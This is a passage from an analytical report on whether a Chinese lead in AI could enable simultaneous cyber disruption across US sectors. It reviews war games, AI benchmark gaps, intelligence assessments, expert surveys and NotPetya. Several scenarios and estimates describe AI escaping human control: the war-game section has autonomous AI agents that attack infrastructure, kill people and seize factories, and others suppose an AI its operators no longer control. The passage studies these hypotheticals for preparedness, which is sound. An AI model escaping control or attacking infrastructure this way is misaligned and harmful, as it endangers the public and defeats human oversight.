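2. The lawmakers protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, carriers, terminals and government customers.
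3. The lawmakers continued to defend a broad range of targets. Red Kraken went after undefended AI logistics software and corrupted the data that planners used to forecast demand, schedule cargo and assign scarce capacity.

### Why only the ports stopped

In the first move, the attacker could choose among ten targets but put its effort into one, which the scoring rule encouraged. Suppose, for illustration, that each side had 20 tokens and the defender placed two on every target. The attacker would need five tokens to win any target, so it could win at most four. If it spread its tokens evenly, it would win none. To win all ten, it would need 50 tokens, two and a half times as many as the defender.

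Real attackers face a similar choice, because skilled hackers who spend months on a port cannot spend the same months on a railway. A large AI lead could ease the shortage of experts that Sulmeyer describes, which would be like giving the attacker the extra tokens. But the attacker would need a big surplus, and a defender with good AI would have more tokens too.

The later moves show how attacking a shared dependency can reach several targets with fewer tokens. Railways, ports and military contractors, for example, may all use the same logistics software. Nobody was defending it in the third move, so Red Kraken needed only three tokens to win it. The attack on the ports could also affect other sectors, since CSIS expects congestion at a few terminals to spread to trucking, rail schedules and warehouses. The delays would build up over days, though, and trains would still run.

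The game could not show finance and energy failing together, because neither was among the ten surfaces. The committees' press release, carried by EIN Presswire, lists utilities among the targets, but CSIS's own list has no power or water companies. CSIS measures Red Kraken's success by the time China gained while the Americans reopened the ports and untangled the supply network, so Red Kraken did not need to hit every sector. An attacker that wants a week's delay may prefer a narrow attack, which leaves its intentions ambiguous and gives the victim less reason to retaliate.

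The exercise is even weaker evidence about the effects of an AI lead. According to the press release, it examined the implications of China obtaining "Mythos-level" AI, which would mean catching up with the United States, not overtaking it. Representative Michael McCaul, who led the lawmakers' participation, concluded that it was time "to gain a decisive American lead in the AI race". The game does not support this conclusion, because CSIS did not compare a China ahead in AI with one behind. Red Kraken also chose targets but did no hacking. The tokens determined whether the attacks worked, so the game tested whether an AI system could plan a campaign, not whether it could break into a port.

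CSIS says the game demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but it does not compare the agent's choices with those of Chinese planners. It also notes that the attack on the ports resembled the work of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group found inside American infrastructure. The resemblance is little evidence of the agent's accuracy, since the agent was trained on past Chinese operations. That training also covered only detected operations, which may not include China's best.

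SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* reports that US intelligence does not believe China is planning to invade Taiwan in 2027. But the simulated scenario required only a quarantine, and China could attack civilian services without invading. *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the organisers of another Taiwan exercise think Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt these services and put pressure on Taipei without starting a war.

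### Cyber Surprise

RAND's exercise Cyber Surprise is built around the AI lead, which Red Kraken left out. It belongs to a series called "Day After AGI". The series uses a method that RAND had earlier applied to nuclear proliferation and, in *Strategic Information Warfare*, to attacks on information systems. Ten to 16 people usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies. They hear a briefing about a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and discuss what to recommend. In a second turn, the crisis usually gets worse. The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation.

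RAND ran the war game Cyber Surprise six times in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials, according to a newsletter article, *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that can analyse code, write it and repair its flaws. As LING MAO comes into use, it closes the security holes American spies relied on, and the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks.

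Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling disruptions just before a typhoon that threatens its chip production and communications. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive. The attacker could also be an AI system that its operators no longer control, or a third party taking advantage of the confusion.

Many participants wanted to act aggressively. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using whatever access the United States still had to Chinese networks, and others raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". For example, if the United States had access to 100 Chinese systems and lost 20 a day, waiting three days for better evidence would leave only 40. China's lead would therefore put pressure on Washington even if China used it only for defence.

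This exercise comes closest to the full claim about simultaneous disruption, since it has a likely hostile state, a sudden AI advantage and attacks on several sectors within a week. But RAND's designers scripted all of these. The participants did not have to work out how LING MAO could bring down a bank and a telephone network together, and they never learned for certain that it had. The exercise does show how they reacted when they feared a lasting shift in power. They reacted without knowing how capable LING MAO was or how far comparable American models had progressed, so they could not be sure that China was ahead.

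Their reaction fits Mueller's warning that fear of a rival's lead can itself provoke an attack. RAND is studying this danger with a separate game, Breakwater. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game explores when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI progress, and how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they will take. RAND has so far offered only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

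### Two Moonshots

In Two Moonshots, which RAND also ran six times, participants disagreed about whether an AI lead would matter for long. The scenario opened with news that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for direct support.

Participants had to judge whether either claim was believable. They also debated how American security would suffer if China reached AGI first. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the advantage would last. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured aggressive measures, while those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

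Participants also disagreed about how much time they had, because they defined AGI differently. Someone who thinks AGI is a system that will quickly become superhuman has to decide within weeks, while someone who thinks it is a system that does office work very well can wait to see how fast companies adopt it.

Many participants agreed on ways to help American companies move faster, often recommending more investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. A government could want faster progress for ordinary economic reasons, so these recommendations are not evidence that participants considered a Chinese lead decisive.

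### Finding out who attacked

A government has to know who attacked it before it can retaliate. RAND built uncertainty about the attacker into its Robot Insurgency scenario, which it ran four times from the spring of 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack takes over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators establish that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are seizing control of factories, with no known motive.

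Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, found that participants in the first turn favoured responses that could not be combined:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
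| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Essential partner |

If officials wrongly blamed China for an attack by a rogue AI agent, they would mobilise against the country whose help they needed most. Mistaking a Chinese attack for the work of a rogue agent would lead them to share information about their damaged networks with the attacker.

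CSIS found similar confusion in an earlier set of war games about deadly cyberattacks. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, concludes that policymakers have no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. CSIS's *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity* quotes one participant who recommended a proportional response "as soon as we figure out what a proportional response is". The fuller text of the study, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), explains that players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less certain that a government was behind the attack.

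In RAND's exercises, by contrast, uncertainty often made people bolder. Participants in Robot Insurgency said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action, and many players in Cyber Surprise wanted to strike without proof. The difference may be that participants who are unsure only about who attacked can wait for evidence, while those who also expect another attack, or the loss of their own access, see waiting as dangerous. A hostile state with a real AI lead would probably put its victims in the second position, because they would not know what it could do next.

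Uncertainty about the attacker has less effect on defensive measures. The participants in Robot Insurgency identified several steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they did not know which systems to protect or disconnect. With nothing better available, they started from the government's general list of critical sectors, which does not identify the equipment most at risk. They also doubted whether the government could shut down selected systems at short notice, since private companies own most of them and some are imported.

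In the second turn, participants in all four runs wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing for dealing with a rogue AI agent. The incident channel that Trump and Xi have agreed to set up could eventually serve that purpose, but it would be hard to rely on in a crisis where China was a suspect.

An attacker can also make attribution harder by exploiting public anger. In seven Societal Warfare games that RAND held between June 2025 and April 2026, China ran an influence campaign that played on American fears about AI and job losses, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without good communication with federal agencies.

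### Inverted Rook, a campaign on paper

The most detailed American scenario of an attack on many sectors is Inverted Rook, a hypothetical campaign that does not include an AI lead. Kane, Webber and colleagues describe it in *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks*, which RAND prepared for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and published in June 2024. They based the case study on published literature and interviews with experts, and nobody played it as a war game.

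The study groups infrastructure into communications, finance, health care, municipal services, energy, transport and water. Its unnamed adversary invades an American ally and then tries to keep the United States from intervening. The campaign has three phases:

1. **Constraining decisions.** A fake extremist group, created by the adversary, calls for attacks on electrical substations around Washington. Three attacks leave 500,000 people without power for about two days during a heat wave. Ransomware then shuts down some local government services, and emergency crews arrive late.
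2. **Delaying deployment.** Malware disables control systems at ports and on railways, and a simultaneous attack hits the logistics software of companies that load military cargo. The adversary also targets the shipping firms and airlines that would carry American troops and equipment.
3. **Breaking public support.** In December, malware cuts off power to half of the Washington region for 72 hours. Water systems, traffic signals and hospitals begin to fail, a hacker alters the chemicals at a water plant in New Jersey, and cyberattacks close the stock market for two days. Several thousand people die in the campaign.

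Even in this worst case, only some of the failures happen at the same time. The first phase takes place in hot weather and the third in winter, so the campaign lasts for months. The overlapping failures in the third phase come mostly from the loss of electricity, though separate attacks also hit municipal services, water and finance.

The size of the disaster depends heavily on numbers chosen for the study. It notes that many facilities have backup power designed to last no more than 48 hours, so a 72-hour outage leaves them without power for at least a day. If engineers had restored electricity after 40 hours, many of these hospitals could have kept running throughout. The study does not establish that an attacker could keep the power off for 72 hours rather than 40, although the extra 32 hours may turn a serious emergency into one with hundreds of deaths from cold.

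Kane and colleagues anticipate the objection that their scenario is fantasy by pointing out that adversaries have already tested the capabilities needed for each type of attack. They cite real intrusions and acts of sabotage, but different groups carried these out, for different reasons and over many years. A state would have to combine such attacks in the right order against an alert opponent, which is much harder. AI could help with that coordination, and a version of the scenario in which the attacker had much better AI than the defender would be more relevant to the claim that a decisive lead in AI could disrupt many sectors at once.

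The scenario is more convincing about the competing demands on responders. After the third phase, the president calls up the National Guard of Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia for federal service, while state governors want to keep their troops for emergencies at home. Much of the medical capacity of the US Army and Air Force is in the National Guard, so the same doctors could be needed in a disaster area and overseas. Some military cyber specialists are also reservists who work for private companies, and calling them up could weaken those companies' defences during an attack.

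Companies might add to the demand for state and local emergency help. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* describes a game in which private firms relied heavily on local emergency managers and state resources such as the National Guard once an attack had caused physical damage or deaths. In 2025, RAND ran WEST ROOK, a war game that examined how California's state and local officials and their federal partners set priorities under stress, according to its report *Preparing the Homeland for Great-Power Conflict* (2026).

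Exercises can also draw attention to shared dependencies. After a tabletop exercise on a nation-state attack, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience* recommended that policymakers address "IT concentration risk", the danger that arises when too many organisations rely on the same few technology suppliers.

### Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

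European officials have practised for an AI emergency caused by criminals rather than a hostile state. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers whose government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT, an invented frontier model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks.

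In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The ministers could no longer limit the damage by pressuring FlowGPT's developer, because criminals could run the rival model on their own computers.

This scenario concerns misuse, not the claim about China, because no hostile state attacks anyone and no country has a decisive lead. But it shows how slowly a government might recognise a crisis that builds through many smaller attacks. Participants had no agreed threshold for a national emergency, so they spent time debating whether they faced one instead of responding. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide what to protect first. A hostile state could exploit both weaknesses.

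The officials were also reluctant to act against a company they had supported, because doing so meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. They had to rely on the company's own account of the risks. In a race with China, a government might be even less willing to restrain its leading AI developer, even if attackers were using that developer's model.

### What the designers decide in advance

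Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim of its AGI exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". By the time RAND published its first report on them, it had run them 52 times across nine scenarios. The runs provide a lot of evidence about how people discuss such crises, but not about how likely the crises are, because designers choose the starting events. They could begin all 52 runs with a successful cyberattack even if such attacks rarely succeed in practice.

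The designers also decide how strong the defence is. Participants in Robot Insurgency had to assume that technology and politics had changed little in 12 to 18 months and that known vulnerabilities were comparable to today's, so the attacker used future AI against present-day networks. This would be a reasonable assumption if a hostile state gained its lead suddenly and in secret. If AI improved gradually, however, banks and power companies would have time to use it to fix some of their vulnerabilities.

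The exercises are also limited by who takes part. Smith and colleagues report that the four Robot Insurgency groups had 50 places between them. Current or former senior officials filled seven, government staff ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere the other 33. In one run, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts. Their recommendations are some guide to how informed people reason, but a real cabinet would have more intelligence reports, more at stake and more than two hours. The researchers also adjusted the scenario between runs, so the groups did not all respond to exactly the same crisis.

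RAND plans to run Robot Insurgency again with changes such as letting participants identify the attacker quickly or giving them better-protected infrastructure. If they made different decisions than earlier participants did, that would indicate which preparations were worth paying for.

Designers could test in the same way whether an AI lead affects how officials respond. Half the groups could face a China well ahead in AI, and the other half a China with models equal to America's. The attack and the sectors it hit would be the same for both. If both halves responded alike, officials would be reacting to the damage and not to the lead. Such games could not show whether a lead would make the damage possible, which is a technical question.

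## Measurements and expert judgements of who leads in AI

The United States led in the tests that researchers had published by October 2026, usually by four to eight months. Exercises can start with China ahead, but only because their designers write that into the scenario. As far as outsiders can tell, no adversary of the United States had taken the lead, so the first of the five steps had not happened.

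Bessent's and Sacks's estimates of three to nine months are close to what the tests found. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models. Two sources cover cyber skills in particular: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements that runs to October 2026.

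| Tester | Comparison | Period | Average or estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months (between 4 and 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models, nine benchmarks | 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
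| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and closed models, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Several of these rows compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. In practice the two comparisons are similar, because China's best public models are often open. In Epoch's May 2026 data, for example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 points, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through an online service, scored 149.1.

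The testers disagree about whether open models are catching up. AISI's tests show the gap narrowing from the 6 to 10 months it measured on cyber tasks through most of 2025. Epoch's index shows the lag growing slightly from the three-month average it found up to October 2025, but a difference of one month is small compared with the effect of choosing another method.

### From scores to months

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the world's leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted the days since the most recent date when the world's leading model at the time was not significantly better.

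Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 points. That was above GPT-5 (150, released in August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November 2025). Going by these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 had caught up with the frontier as it stood on 17 November, so it was five months behind. That lag would then grow by a day every day until someone released a better open model, when it would suddenly shrink. A gap measured just after a big Chinese release will therefore be smaller than one measured just before it.

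The scores are also uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random selections of the benchmark results. It treated an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This is a generous test, and when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose from four months to six.

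Another method converts the difference in points into time. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a rise of 8 points takes about seven months. The same index can therefore give a valid gap of four, six or seven months, depending on the method.

All of these measurements show how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a different index. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but when GLM-5.2 got there, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

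On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as an American model from February. Progress was uneven between those dates, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps, which could well take them more than four months.

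Percentages can mislead even more, because a small percentage gap can represent many months of progress. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model was only 2.7 percent behind the best American one, compared with a gap of between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. On Epoch's index, 8 points is only about 5 percent of the leading model's score, yet OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain roughly that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

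### Secret models, copied answers and uneven skills

Public benchmarks probably understate the leader's advantage. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would increase Epoch's estimate of the gap from four months to nearly eight, which is what CAISI found with a set of benchmarks that included two whose questions were not public. But the same article suggests that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because people who run them often pay an outside company to host the Chinese model, to keep the questions from leaking, and the hosted version may perform worse than the original.

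Neither the United States nor China releases all its AI models. According to Epoch, the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models, which would make the true American lead larger. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models the public cannot use, so the gap may be smaller or larger than it appears.

If China's public models are seven months behind America's, a secret Chinese model would have to be more than seven months ahead of China's public ones to take the lead, even if American companies had no secret models of their own. Seven months is about the gap between two generations of OpenAI's models. A government could conceal such a project, but the project would need a great many chips.

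Chinese companies also appear to have narrowed the gap by distillation, or training on the answers of American models. The US agencies' September 2026 advisory accused six companies of doing this, according to Petr Svab of The Epoch Times. The ten defence and cybersecurity experts he consulted disagreed about how much distillation had helped. If it helped a lot, the measured gap is a weaker guide to what Chinese companies could achieve alone, and the gap might widen if American companies found a way to stop the copying. A company that depends on a rival's answers would also find it hard to overtake that rival, because once it caught up it would have nothing better to copy.

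The gap also differs between skills within one field. AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 was four months behind. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as a model released nearly seven months before it. It may have been weak at hacking or at keeping to a long plan, and the test could not separate the two.

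Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in preliminary tests by CAISI and AISI. But according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it could not complete the hardest level of a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain this. That would make sense if American models refuse to answer the most dangerous questions, leaving few answers to copy.

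The Chinese models cost less to use. One attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either of two American models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of 100 attempts with the American models, an attacker could make about 7,000 with DeepSeek's. The extra attempts would help if the model succeeds one time in a thousand, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

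### Chips, electricity and money

The United States appears to lead China by more in hardware than in models, though the evidence on hardware is less precise. Most of Svab's ten experts agreed that the United States has more computing power and better chips. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute said China lacked the computing power to compete with American frontier models. The Epoch Times is a strongly anti-Beijing newspaper, and several of the experts work for companies that sell AI or security services, so their agreement is weak evidence by itself.

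Epoch's estimates of training compute point the same way. The index data lists GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, a figure Epoch labels speculative, and Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one-eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 was released less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index, compared with GPT-5's 150. So a large advantage in computing power gave a fairly small advantage in time. The Chinese developers may have been efficient, they may have copied, or following may take fewer resources than leading.

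Computing power also determines how much use a country can make of a model. If two states had identical models but one had ten times as many chips, that state could run ten times as many automated hackers or researchers, even though a comparison of benchmark scores would show no gap between the two.

American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times the Chinese figure of $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web. The comparison leaves out government money, which US intelligence agencies list among China's strengths. Scott Ebeling, an energy consultant quoted by Svab, estimates that large Chinese data centres pay about half as much for electricity as American ones. He adds that an American company now waits two years for an electrical transformer that it could get in 14 weeks in 2020. If electricity replaces chips as the main constraint on AI, as some of the experts expect, the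 American lead in computing power could shrink even if Chinese chips don't improve.

### Adoption by companies and armed forces

China clearly leads in some kinds of adoption. The Next Web reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and files 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents. Robot installations are a better sign of use than patents, which a company can file without making anything.

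In surveys of AI use, the United States ranks only 24th in the world, with an adoption rate of 28 percent, compared with 61 percent in Singapore and 54 percent in the United Arab Emirates, according to Stanford figures quoted by The Cipher Brief. Singapore's higher rate does not raise fears that it will dominate the United States, because adoption adds to a country's power only in combination with its size, its industry and the quality of the AI it adopts.

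No comparable ranking exists for armed forces, and the evidence consists mostly of examples. American forces use AI for intelligence and planning, but Perez considers its use at the tactical level the greater challenge. The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so soldiers cannot build them into equipment that must work when an enemy cuts the connection. The Pentagon also fell out with Anthropic, the first company to put frontier models on its classified networks, over the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

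Analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, found that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek to modernise its health care. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a joint investigation by three European news organisations into a proposed exchange of Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. Such data could make a mediocre model more useful in war than a better one trained without it. None of these examples shows which military is ahead.

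### Can a few months matter?

If armed forces need years to absorb a new technology, a few months' difference between models should hardly affect them. Suppose, for illustration, that the American military takes five years to put a model into service, and the Chinese military takes three years with models that are seven months behind. American forces would be using frontier models from 60 months ago, and Chinese forces the equivalent of those from 43 months ago. The models China's military uses would therefore be 17 months ahead of those the American military uses.

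A lag of months can still mean a large difference in what the models can do. Researchers often measure a model by the longest task it can complete, timed by how long a skilled person would take. If that length doubles every *d* months, the longest task for a model that is *m* months behind is the leader's divided by 2^(*m*/*d*). With a doubling every four months, a model four months behind can complete tasks half as long as the leader's, and a model seven months behind can complete tasks about 30% as long. When the leader can complete a 16-hour task, those two models can complete tasks of eight hours and about five hours.

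This advantage is real but brief. If a damaging operation took ten hours of skilled work, the leader could automate it today and the follower could automate it in roughly one to four months.

People who expect AI research to speed up reply that the doubling time will shorten. The table shows how many times shorter the follower's tasks would be at different doubling times, including for a 14-month gap, the widest Epoch recorded.

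| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 months | 2 | 3.4 | 11 |
| 14 months | 4 | 11 | 128 |

At the fastest rate of progress, a model seven months behind would be able to do a single day of office work when the leading model could do two weeks of it. Aschenbrenner and his critics can therefore accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether a lead of months matters.

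A lead of a few months seems most likely to matter in cyber operations, because hackers can adopt a new model quickly. Even there, those who are behind can still do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which was half a year behind the frontier, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates.

### The US intelligence assessment of March 2026

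The U.S. Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment (2026) describes China as the "most capable competitor" in AI. The agencies judge that China aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships to spread AI at scale. They also write that leadership gives the United States a first-mover advantage, and that other countries' progress is challenging American economic competitiveness and national security.

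They do not call that advantage decisive or estimate its size in months. They use stronger language about quantum computing, whose early developers they expect to gain an "extraordinary technological advantage" in processing security information and breaking encryption. For AI, they list uses in targeting, weapons design, intelligence analysis and cyber operations, and add that people must keep control of the machines.

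The assessment's cyber section contains part of the multi-sector claim. In it, the agencies call China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government, business and critical infrastructure networks. They warn that foreign attackers, including criminals, can disrupt or destroy infrastructure or position themselves in advance to do so. But the section does not mention AI, so the agencies treat the danger as already present and independent of a Chinese lead in AI.

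The assessment deserves weight because the people who wrote it can see secret evidence about Chinese programmes. But readers cannot check that evidence, and the public version gives little of the reasoning behind its conclusions. The assessment also mainly covers the coming year and uses information up to 14 March 2026, before Mythos appeared.

A month later, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a more urgent warning that frontier AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away, not years, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). This is closer to the claim about widespread disruption, but it describes a danger from the models themselves, which a country could use without leading in AI.

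### What security practitioners believe

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Eighty-seven percent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and more than 93 percent had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey had over 70 questions on subjects including warfare, cybersecurity, nuclear weapons and the loss of control over AI.

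Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 72 percent of respondents placed misuse by adversaries among the top three threats that advanced AI poses to American security. Automated disinformation came next, at 51 percent. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI were each chosen by 39 percent. Fifty-four percent thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

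"Misuse by adversaries" does not require the adversary to be ahead. Respondents were concerned that an adversary's AI could erode American technological superiority, but the survey's headline results include no estimate of who leads, by how much, or whether a Chinese lead would disrupt several sectors. The results are more informative about later steps in the argument. Respondents thought the main limits on turning AI into military power were workforce skills, data organisation and the speed of purchasing, rather than the technology. They saw slow response as the biggest weakness in defending against AI threats, which bears on recovery. They expected AI to help cyber defenders a good deal, but to help attackers first.

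They also expected rapid progress. Sixty-three percent thought systems resembling AGI would exist by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035, with something like superintelligence about five years later. They disagreed widely about the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent.

The survey had only 111 respondents, so its percentages are rough. Even if they had been a random sample of all such practitioners, the 54 percent who expect more escalation could represent anything from about 45 to 63 percent of the profession. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the survey and was a partner in it, which may have influenced the choice of questions and who chose to answer them.

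The report's respondents gave AGI dates similar to those of professional forecasters, which the report treats as a sign that both groups have noticed the same leap in capability. Another explanation is that the respondents had read the forecasts. People who follow the same news and attend the same briefings can agree without adding independent evidence.

Expert opinion is most reliable on matters that experts have observed directly. A procurement official with 20 years' experience knows how long the Pentagon takes to buy software, and a network defender knows how quickly a utility repairs its systems. Nobody has experience of a hostile state with a decisive AI lead, so experts must reason about one from the same theories and partial evidence as everyone else. Their beliefs still matter because many of them write threat assessments and would advise a president in a crisis.

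Svab quotes Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" remark and reports that most of his ten experts thought the situation might be slightly less apocalyptic, though they would not play it down. They also agreed that China was unlikely to win the race outright.

### The American lead as seen from China

According to The Cipher Brief, DeepSeek acknowledged when it released V4 that the model trailed the best American ones by about three to six months. CAISI, an American agency, put the gap at about eight months. DeepSeek wants customers to think its model is nearly as good as the best, and an American agency may be quicker to see an American lead. Both figures could also be honest results of different tests.

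Chinese officials talk more about what the United States might do with its lead than about how large the lead is. Chen Yixin, in a warning about two American models, implied that they could do things Chinese defenders were not ready for. If Sun Chenghao is right to fear restrictions on technology more, control over chips is the dangerous part of the American lead, and it may last longer than a few months' advantage in models.

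If Brian Tse is right that Beijing sees AI as something like electricity, a short lag at the frontier should also worry it less than slow adoption. A factory owner gains more from installing a slightly older model this year than from waiting for the best one. This would fit the US agencies' description of China spreading AI at scale, although China's plan to lead by 2030 suggests that it is not content to be second.

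Unnamed insiders told The Epoch Times that Beijing suspects American proposals to cooperate on AI safety are attempts to learn what Chinese systems can do and where they are weak. The newspaper is hostile to the Chinese government, so its report should be treated with caution, but the suspicion is plausible. A government that held it would want to keep its best models away from foreign testers whether it was ahead or behind, which would make the published gap between American and Chinese models a less reliable measure of the real one.

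## What state cyber operations and large outages have shown

Two events of the past decade give some idea of how far a failure could spread through a real economy and how long repairs would take, which benchmark scores cannot show. In 2017 the malware NotPetya spread out of Ukraine and disabled companies around the world. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their computers. Neither event involved AI, and the second was an accident, but each reached many sectors from a single supplier.

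### NotPetya, 2017

NotPetya spread from the servers of a little-known Ukrainian software firm to multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk, the drug maker Merck, FedEx's European subsidiary TNT Express, the building-materials group Saint-Gobain, the food company Mondelēz and the consumer-goods maker Reckitt Benckiser. Together, these six reported about $2.3 billion in damage, and the White House estimated the total at $10 billion. The companies' figures exclude most of the harm in Ukraine, the intended target.

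In January 2018, the CIA attributed the NotPetya attack to hackers connected to Russian military intelligence, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia the next month. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the malware had also infected Russian computers. That is a weak defence, because malware that spreads by itself can infect its maker's own country. If the two governments are right, Russia's hackers could not confine the damage to their enemy.

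At Maersk, NotPetya disrupted loading and unloading systems at 76 ports. It also destroyed online backups and all but one copy of the company's Active Directory, the database that controls access to parts of a network. According to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO says NotPetya devastated several unnamed US firms*, the last copy survived because a power cut kept the Lagos office offline during the attack. Staff flew it to Copenhagen and rebuilt the network from it. Recovering the directory alone took nine days.

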